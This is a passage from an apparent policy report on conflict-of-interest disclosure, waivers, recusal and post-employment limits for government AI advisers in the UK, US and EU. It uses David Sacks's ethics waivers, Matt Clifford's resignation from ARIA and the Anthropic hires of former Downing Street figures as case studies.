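- **Foundation grants.** Ottoline Leyser, a botanist, held a grant from the Gatsby Charitable Foundation.
- **Research funders.** Brooke Rogers, a behavioural scientist, listed more than ten, including Deloitte and Unilever.

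The professor's four interests would probably all appear on a register like this, but some members' entries are much more detailed than others. Lord Browne's is unusually full, probably because he also had to follow the disclosure rules of the House of Lords. Suranga Chandratillake's entry listed one business interest, his partnership in the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, but not the companies the firm had invested in.

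Some entries were also out of date. In 2021 the council described the register as updated quarterly, yet in the December 2024 copy several entries had last been reviewed in 2021 or 2022. One still listed Adrian Smith, then president of the Royal Society, as a member of the government's AI Council, which had closed by 2023. The council also deletes members' entries from the register when they leave. To find out what interests a member had when the council gave a particular piece of advice, readers need a saved copy from that time.

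The Industrial Strategy Advisory Council updates its information more often but publishes less of it. Members confirm their interests at the start of each quarterly meeting, and the public register includes only financial interests of "direct relevance" to the council's work (Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, 2026). Under financial interests, all 14 members with full entries give the same statement that they have declared everything and that it is being managed under Cabinet Office guidance, and none lists any shareholdings.

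Clare Barclay, who chairs the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, is a senior executive at Microsoft. Her entry lists the job and includes a statement that Microsoft supplies the government but that she is not personally involved in commercial negotiations. It doesn't show whether she owns Microsoft shares. Two other members sit on the council because they lead other public bodies, and the council refers questions about their interests to those bodies. The professor's post and consultancy would probably appear on this register, while her shares might be covered by the standard sentence.

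Publication took some pressure. In April 2025 an MP asked whether the government would publish the members' declarations. The minister replied that members had declared their interests under the appointments process, according to Parallel Parliament's *Industrial Strategy Advisory Council* (2025). The 2026 register came out in March 2026.

AISI's advisory board and the prime minister's AI advisers do not appear to have public registers of their own, though their roles are sometimes recorded elsewhere. For instance, the *Register of interests* (2025) of ARIA, the research funding agency, recorded that its chair, Matt Clifford, had advisory roles with both AISI and the prime minister. But ARIA doesn't publish the shareholdings that its board members disclose to it, so readers couldn't see what Clifford owned. This lack of public information is strange, because people who advise on AI safety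 are much more likely than most members of a general science council to have ties to AI developers.

### European declarations

The European Commission requires a personal declaration of interests only from expert group members who serve as individuals and must act independently. It publishes the declarations in its online register of expert groups, and these members must report changes while they serve. The other four types of member do not have to file one. They are people who represent a widely shared interest, such as that of consumers; members who speak for a particular organisation; national authorities; and other public bodies.

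Organisations, and people who represent a shared interest, must instead join the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of groups that lobby the EU institutions. The register identifies each organisation and gives a rough figure for its lobbying spending, but it does not cover the private finances of the person who attends the meetings. An executive who speaks for an AI company in Brussels therefore does not have to disclose those finances, for much the same reason that a representative member in Washington does not.

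The professor could apply to the AI Act's scientific panel as an individual, but she would probably have to give up her consultancy first. The Commission would publish her declaration, and because the form also covers support for her research body, the foundation's grant would be visible. Neither American form would normally reveal that grant to the public.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, has an even more useful system. Its experts renew their declarations every year, and anyone can look up an expert by name and see which drug companies they have worked for, in what role and when. The declarations include company grants to the expert's institution if the money supports the expert's own work. But the EMA designed its form around drug companies, so a similar grant from an independent foundation would normally not appear.

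| Appointment | Who receives the declaration | When the professor updates it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US special government employee, unpaid | Agency ethics officials | Every year, or before meetings at the FDA | Nothing, unless she gets a financial waiver |
| US representative member | Nobody | Never | Her name and whom she represents |
| UK Council for Science and Technology | The council | Quarterly in principle | Probably all four interests, mostly without values |
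| UK Industrial Strategy Advisory Council | The council's secretariat | At each quarterly meeting | Her jobs; shares only if directly relevant |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission | When her interests change | Her full declaration |

### What the forms miss

Grants to members' employers cause the most trouble for AI councils, because so many independent members work at universities. A large university has thousands of funders, and listing them all wouldn't show readers which ones pay for a professor's own laboratory, which is what they need to know. Britain's Food Standards Agency already handles this by making its scientific advisers declare "non-personal" interests, roughly those that benefit their department but not them, under the policy described in its *COT register of interests*.

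A laboratory may also receive free computing time or early access to a model. A form designed around salaries and shares could easily miss both because neither is income. A council could ask members to list any in-kind support for their work from an AI developer.

Unpaid posts are easier to record. Form 450 covers positions outside government, paid or unpaid. The Department for Business and Trade's *DBT register of board members' interests 2026 to 2027* (2026) marks each job as paid or unpaid. UKRI's *Register of interests for members of the Research England Council* (2026) has one column for unpaid work with relevant bodies and another for investments in organisations that receive its funding. Any AI register should include unpaid posts, because a seat on a company's advisory board had the strongest link to favourable votes in the American drug studies.

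Future jobs are much harder to disclose. American law treats a company's financial interests as an adviser's own while she is negotiating a job with it. The EMA requires its experts to report plans to join a drug company. The two British councils' registers have headings for current and sometimes past posts, but not future ones. None of these rules covers an adviser who merely hopes that a company will hire her one day, and no form could, because she has nothing definite to report.

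Donors who give through an intermediary can also go undisclosed. Leyser's entry names the Gatsby foundation, and readers can easily find out whose fortune created it. But suppose the professor's $300,000 came from a charity that gets 60% of its income from one investor in AI companies. Her declaration would name only the charity, even though about $180,000 of her grant would trace back to the investor. Councils could ask members to name any donor who supplies more than, say, a fifth of an intermediary's money. The professor may not know who those donors are, so the charity would have to provide their names.

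Checking what advisers disclose is a wider problem. American drug and device companies must report what they pay doctors to a public database called Open Payments, and the Federation of American Scientists wants agencies to compare advisers' forms against it. A mismatch would give staff a reason to ask questions, even though the FDA's doubts about outside sources may be justified in some cases. AI companies have no similar duty to report what they pay academics, so an official would have little chance of noticing if the professor forgot or hid her consultancy.

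### Privacy and the supply of advisers

Full disclosure can intrude on the privacy of members' relatives. The British science council's register named one member's husband and listed his business posts. Another member's entry gave only the name of a company, with the word "husband" in brackets. The second entry was less intrusive and still gave readers the information they needed about a possible conflict.

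Disclosing the value of holdings raises a similar problem. Readers need to know whether a holding is worth $2,000 or $2 million, but not the exact figure, so wide ranges would be enough for most purposes. Councils could also leave out anything unrelated to their work, as long as someone other than the member decides what is related. The Industrial Strategy Advisory Council follows that principle, but its register lists no investments, and readers can't tell whether that is because the council applies the principle very strictly or because its members have so few relevant investments.

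Some good candidates may refuse a seat if they have to publish their finances. The Federation of American Scientists reports that membership of federal advisory committees fell by 14% under the first Trump administration and treats this as a sign of recruitment problems. But the government also disbanded committees in those years, which would have reduced membership even if recruitment had been easy. The federation's complaint about paperwork is more convincing. Some members have to complete the same form before every meeting even when nothing has changed. An online system that let them confirm their previous answers would fix that without hiding anything from the public.

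Public disclosure has not stopped European or British bodies from finding members. The EU's scientific panel filled all 60 seats even though the Commission publishes its members' declarations. The British science council removed eight departing members from its register and added eight new ones in a single update. Some experts may still have stayed away, since governments rarely reveal who declined. Disclosure is probably most likely to deter people with large private investments, and a council might reasonably decide that it can do without some of them.

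Even with better forms, disclosure can make advice more biased, as it did when advisers in laboratory experiments revealed a conflict. Officials should therefore read a declaration before they appoint someone or assign a task, while they can still choose another person. For everyone else, the easiest improvement would be to keep old entries online with their dates. This would reveal nothing the council hadn't already published, and readers could match a piece of advice to the interests its authors had when they wrote it.

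## Waivers, recusal and later jobs

When officials find a conflict of interest in an adviser's declaration, the adviser can sell the asset, withdraw from some of the work, get permission to carry on, or give up the post. David Sacks had official permission to advise the US president on AI while he and his firm kept more than 400 AI-related investments. In Britain, Matt Clifford planned to keep chairing a public research funder after joining Anthropic, but decided to resign four days after the news came out. Governments also limit what people may do after leaving office. Two British lobbying bans on former Downing Street figures who joined Anthropic have expired.

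### Four ways to deal with a conflict

Suppose officials learn that the professor from the previous section owns $40,000 of shares in an AI company. If she sells them, she no longer gains when the company does. But if she paid $10,000 for them and owes 20% tax on the gain, selling brings a $6,000 tax bill that she could otherwise have put off. American law lets most federal officials defer this tax when they sell to comply with ethics rules, but not special government employees. Stakes in start-ups are even harder to sell because they often have no ready buyer.

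She could instead keep the shares and recuse herself, leaving the room whenever the council discusses the company. She would give up nothing, but the council would lose her knowledge of the subject she may know best. A waiver would let her take part in those discussions with the conflict unchanged. Declining the seat would remove the conflict, but the council would lose her expertise on every subject.

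### The American criminal rule

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. These interests include those of the employee's spouse, minor children, business partners and outside employer, and of any organisation with which the employee is negotiating a job. The maximum prison sentence is one year, or five years for a wilful offence.

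The limit to "particular matters" leaves out broad policy but still covers two kinds of decision. A safety rule for AI developers is a particular matter "of general applicability", because it focuses on one industry without naming a company. A contract with one developer is a particular matter involving specific parties, and the ethics rules are usually strictest for such matters.

The official who appointed the employee can waive the ban after full disclosure. For most employees, the official must find that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. For special government employees on advisory committees, the official can instead find that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. A large shareholding could fail the first test but pass the second if the expert were hard enough to replace. The Office of Government Ethics,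 which oversees these rules, also exempts some small holdings by regulation, so they need no waiver.

### What David Sacks sold and kept

Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. In January 2025 he became Donald Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, an unpaid post he held as a special government employee. The White House gave him a waiver for cryptocurrency that March, and in June it posted a memo about his AI holdings.

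The crypto waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever, a news outlet that reviewed it. This allowed Sacks to work on rules for the whole industry, but the wording doesn't cover decisions about one company, such as whether to drop a lawsuit against it.

Before the waiver, Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks. They had owned Bitcoin and two other cryptocurrencies, and Sacks had shares in the trading companies Coinbase and Robinhood. *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) also reports that he kept stakes in BitGo, which stores cryptocurrency for clients, and the Bitcoin software developer Lightning Labs. The BitGo stake made up about 2.5% of his assets and the Lightning Labs stake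 another 1.1%.

The June memo showed that Sacks was selling his holdings in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta, according to Axios (2025). He also gave up his Amazon holdings, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

### Why the White House accepted the rest

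The White House conceded in the crypto waiver that Sacks's work could affect the value of his own investments. It judged them unlikely to compromise his work because the private crypto companies he still owned through Craft made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat and a persistent critic of the appointment, described this reasoning in a letter to the ethics office that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published.

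A percentage test treats people with very different wealth alike. If the professor has $1 million, her $40,000 of shares is 4%, slightly more than Sacks's 3.8%. But Shontell (2025), in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, put Sacks's net worth at an estimated $2 billion, and 3.8% of that would be $76 million. The government has not published the total it used, though Warren asked for it.

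Using a percentage makes some sense, since losing $40,000 would hurt most people far more than it would hurt a billionaire. The test works less well for possible gains. Investors buy stakes in start-ups because a few multiply in value, and a $76 million holding that tripled would earn its owner $152 million. Considering crypto and AI in separate documents also makes each look smaller than the two combined.

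The White House decided whether to grant its own adviser a waiver. The law required it to consult the Office of Government Ethics, but according to the waiver, the decision lay "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House. Trump had fired the ethics office's director a month earlier. Warren could not tell whether the office had supported or opposed the waiver.

*Trump's AI adviser faces questions over use of position* (Allyn, 2025) quotes a podcast in which Sacks later described the office as "the ones who concluded that I did not have any conflicts". This is hard to reconcile with the waivers, because only someone with a conflict needs one. He may have meant that his sales and the waivers together left no conflict that the law forbade.

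### The New York Times's count

Late in 2025 the New York Times counted 708 investments in technology companies in Sacks's disclosures. At least 20 involved cryptocurrency and 449 had ties to AI, according to the Revolving Door Project. SFist (2025) noted that the disclosures listed many of the 449 as software or hardware companies, although the companies marketed themselves as AI businesses. The Times concluded that Sacks "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government work.

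Sacks denied it and said the newspaper had "willfully mischaracterized or ignored the facts". He said the job had cost him a lot of money because he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments. He did make the sales, and as a special government employee he would not have qualified for the tax deferral. But the sales don't show how much he could still make from the investments he kept.

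The count measures companies, not money, so a small software firm that has added a chatbot counts for as much as a leading AI developer. How the companies are labelled matters more, because an ethics official who looked only for those listed under "AI" would have missed many that stood to gain from AI policy.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order, which Sacks had helped shape, instructing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure for months. Fewer state rules would probably help many of the companies in Craft's portfolio too. But Sacks had long wanted AI to develop quickly with few restrictions, and he might have pushed for the same order even if he had sold every share. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposed Sacks on AI, told NPR that his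 "bigger problem" was Sacks's judgment rather than his conflicts of interest.

Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. She is right that a waiver protects its holder from prosecution for the work it covers. She also claimed that the White House meant to help Sacks profit, but the published reasoning can't show whether that was the motive.

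Shontell, who edits Fortune, defended the appointment. She recalled the 2018 Senate hearing at which the 84-year-old Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money, and asked who people would rather have in charge of AI policy. Sacks told her that people learn things in the private sector that academics and think-tank staff don't. That may well be true, and it is a reason to hire someone with his experience, but he would still have had that experience if he had sold more. The White House also had more options than Sacks or someone like Hatch. Shontell wanted "radical transparency" from people close to the president, but Sacks's full financial report was confidential.

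### A temporary post and a seat on PCAST

Sacks's temporary status helped him as much as the waivers did. Regular officials may not take outside pay for their government work, but special government employees may, so he could stay a partner at Craft. Warren's letter cited reports that the White House had scaled back the role because he did not want to leave the firm or go through Senate confirmation. Sacks said he wanted to split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley.

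A special government employee may work up to 130 days a year, half of a 260-day working year. Any day with more than trivial official work counts, wherever the person does it, so answering White House email from California could use up a day. In September 2025 eight members of Congress wrote to Sacks to ask how many days he had worked. They noted in the letter, released by Senator Warren's office (2025), that anyone who had worked every business day since the inauguration would have reached 130 days on 25 July. Craft had said that Sacks was dividing his weeks to stay within the limit.

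He left the post in March 2026, saying his time was up. The Daily Signal reported that he had not served the 130 days consecutively. Spread over the 14 months since the inauguration, 130 days is about two days a week, which is plausible for someone with another job. Outsiders cannot check this because they have no record of the days he worked.

When the time limit ended his earlier advisory job, Sacks became co-chair of PCAST, the president's science council. He said he could make recommendations there on a broader range of technology than AI, Reuters reported on 26 March. The council meets a few times a year, so serving on it also uses up far fewer of the days allowed. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that Craft still has a stake in the AI coding company Replit and in Anduril, which sells defence technology to the government, but left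 BitGo in 2026.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury have proposed a law that would bar the White House from issuing such waivers without the ethics office's agreement. Warren's office said the law would also have forced Sacks to withdraw from more matters that affected his investments. Requiring the ethics office's agreement would be a stronger check than its advice is now, provided the president couldn't replace a director who refused.

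### Matt Clifford's five weeks

Clifford, a technology investor, had advised the British prime minister on AI and written the government's plan for expanding the use of AI. He had also chaired ARIA since its foundation in 2022. ARIA is the public research funder that backs the Alignment Project. In the summer of 2026 he accepted a job managing Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America.

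McDonald (2026), the science minister responsible for ARIA, gave Parliament most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic |
| August | Officials and the department's interim permanent secretary agreed safeguards that would let him stay at ARIA |
| 2 September | Anthropic's new hire became public |
| 4 September | Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected in writing |
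| 6 September | Clifford decided to resign |
| 7 September | He announced it, and agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor |

Under the August safeguards, Clifford was to withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA was to make sure that nothing he learned as chair helped the company. Officials therefore knew about the conflict about a month before the public did, and they considered recusal sufficient. Clifford said he was leaving so that his new job would not distract from ARIA's work (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, which could also be true.

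ARIA has a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it does with other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. This meant that Clifford, while he remained chair, was working for one of ARIA's suppliers. Anthropic said that he had no part in ARIA's commercial dealings with the company and could not see them, because ARIA's executives handled them separately with outside lawyers. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

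### Stricter terms until November

The department tightened the safeguards for Clifford's last two months. He now had to stay out of discussions as well as decisions, including those about the wider AI sector if they might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit. He could not use his position to help the company's fundraising or public profile, and he had to tell officials if its public statements seemed to clash with his duties. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards.

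The most useful addition restricted ARIA rather than Clifford, barring it from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic for those two months. A ban like this works even if a chair's colleagues know what he would like them to do, whereas recusal may not. The drawback is that ARIA had to pass up or postpone any such partnership, however good. That is tolerable for two months, but over several years it would put both a research funder and Anthropic at a disadvantage.

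Recusal suits a board member with one narrow interest much better than it suits a chair. Suppose a funder's board considers 40 proposals a year, including two that involve Anthropic and 18 others that involve AI. If the chair withdraws only from the two, he still helps decide whether to fund research that could benefit Anthropic's competitors. If he withdraws from all 20, the board has to consider half its proposals without its chair.

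Some decisions also affect AI without being explicitly about it. When a board moves £20 million from robotics to computing, or chooses its next chief executive, it may change which companies benefit from its research for years. A chair usually has a large say in both. Onwurah described much of ARIA's research as AI-related or "AI-enabled", which would make it very hard to separate decisions about AI from the rest.

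Confidential information is another difficulty, because Clifford could not forget what he had already learned. Researchers might also hesitate to bring ARIA an idea that could threaten Anthropic's business while an Anthropic executive was its chair. The safeguards might keep the proposal from him entirely, but researchers would have to trust them, and ARIA wouldn't know who had decided not to apply.

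The House of Commons letter had asked whether the government would consider any conflict too significant for recusal to resolve. McDonald did not name any such circumstances, but he expressed confidence in the new terms and said he had asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the process. A workable rule would be to estimate, before anyone accepts a second job, how much of the first they could still do. If a chair would miss more than, say, a fifth of the board's business, the government could immediately ask him to choose between the jobs.

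### From Downing Street to Anthropic

Liam Booth-Smith was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street until the Conservatives lost the July 2024 election. He and Sunak both later joined Anthropic, which was free to hire them. At the time, people leaving senior government posts had to seek advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which could recommend a delay or conditions on the new job.

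Booth-Smith applied for an advertised post in external affairs. In its *Advice Letter* (June 2025), ACOBA found little risk that the job was a reward for something he had done in office. He had met Anthropic once, as a silent observer at a meeting between Sunak and three AI companies in May 2023. More than eleven months had passed since he left office, and the committee did not make him wait longer.

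It did attach conditions. For two years from his last day in government, Booth-Smith could not:

- lobby the British government for Anthropic, or have any other contact with it on the company's behalf
- advise Anthropic on bids for government contracts
- advise on any policy that he had personally worked on in Downing Street
- use contacts he had made abroad through his government job to win business for the company.

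If the government contacted him first, he could reply.

Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic that autumn, 14 months after he left office. He said the company approached him after he had stopped leading the opposition, and that he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife founded. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) limited him to strategy, the world economy and geopolitics, and barred him from initiating contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf. As with Booth-Smith, the limits ran for two years from the day he left office. Anthropic promised that other staff would deal with the government.

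The two years began when the men left office, so much of the time had passed before they started work. The conditions limited Booth-Smith for about 13 months at Anthropic and Sunak for about ten, and both sets of limits ended in July 2026. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and separate parliamentary rules against paid lobbying bind them while they sit in the Commons or the Lords.

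The conditions sensibly stopped a former prime minister from ringing a minister about a contract, but they could not stop him from helping Anthropic understand how ministers think, which is probably a large part of what any company wants from a former prime minister. During the Clifford affair, Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy made a related argument to the Guardian. He said that if someone takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government, the state may be in a weaker position to argue for caution later.

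### Who enforces the rules now

The British government closed ACOBA in October 2025, after years of complaints that it could only give advice. The prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took over cases involving former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over those involving senior officials and special advisers. The government also said it would ask ministers who seriously broke the rules to return their severance pay. That is a quarter of a minister's annual salary, so losing it is a small threat to anyone with an offer from a large technology company.

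American law covers a narrower range of conduct than the British conditions but is tougher, because breaking it is a crime. It mostly restricts contacting the government on someone else's behalf. A former official can usually join an AI company at once and privately advise it on how to approach their old agency, as long as a colleague makes the contact. The British conditions would have stopped Booth-Smith from giving some of that advice.

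The EU has more power to stop former officials from taking a job. They must report any new job they take within two years of leaving. If the job is related to their work in their last three years at the institution and could harm its interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions.

| Who leaves | Main limit | How long | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British minister | No lobbying of the government; further conditions case by case | Normally two years | Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards |
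| British senior official or special adviser | Much the same | Up to two years | Civil Service Commission |
| Any US executive branch employee | No representing others in a specific case they worked on | Permanently | Justice Department |
| US senior official | No contact with the old agency to influence it | One year; two for the most senior | Justice Department |
| EU official | The institution can forbid a related job or set conditions | Two years | The former institution |
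| EU senior official | Normally no lobbying of former colleagues on matters they handled | One year | The former institution |
| European commissioner | No lobbying of the Commission on their own portfolio | Two years; three for the president | The Commission, with advice from an ethics committee |

These rules have little effect on the members of most AI councils. In the United States, the permanent ban covers only cases with specific parties, such as a contract or a lawsuit, which excludes a report on AI risk. The one-year ban doesn't apply to a special government employee who worked fewer than 60 days in the last year of service. The British rules cover ministers and civil servants, and council members are usually neither. Experts on the EU's scientific panel are barred from working for an AI provider only during their term. In all three places, a member could write a report favourable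 to AI developers and soon afterwards take a job with one of them without breaking these rules.

Such a person may have been the best candidate. A lobbying ban makes some advisers less valuable to a company, so they have less reason to hope for an offer, but it won't discourage a company that wants their technical skill. For safety institute staff, a paid gap between jobs would deal with the problem more directly. They could still hope for a job with a developer, but their knowledge of tests and of rival companies' models loses value quickly and would be less useful by the time they started. If ten people a year left AISI for AI developers, paying each of them for three months away from both employers, at a salary of £100,000 a year, would cost £250,000, about 0.4% of the institute's budget of roughly £60 million.

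### Choosing a tool

| Tool | What it stops | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Profit from that asset | Beliefs, friendships and other assets |
| Recusal | A direct part in certain decisions | Informal influence, and knowledge already gained |
| Waiver | Prosecution, and the loss of the expert | The whole conflict |
| Refusing or leaving a post | Holding both roles at once | Past ties and hopes for later jobs |
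| Limits on later work | Some lobbying of former colleagues | Private advice to the new employer |

A waiver should be the last resort among these options, because it protects the adviser but does nothing to protect the advice. It can still be right when the interest is small, the expertise is rare and the government publishes its reasons beforehand, as the FDA did for the member with shares in two rival drug companies. Officials could make waivers safer by setting an end date, stating the value of the holding in dollars as well as a percentage, and leaving the decision to someone who doesn't work for the adviser's patron.

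Divestment, recusal and waivers are all poorly suited to a founder who sits on a council about his own industry. Mark Zuckerberg is not going to sell his shares in Meta to join PCAST, and if he withdrew from everything that affected the company, he would have little to do when the council discussed AI. A waiver would make his participation lawful but leave his conflict of interest in place. If the council wants his views, it could invite him as a witness, question him in public and publish his answers. It would learn most of what he knows about building AI systems without giving him a vote on the report.
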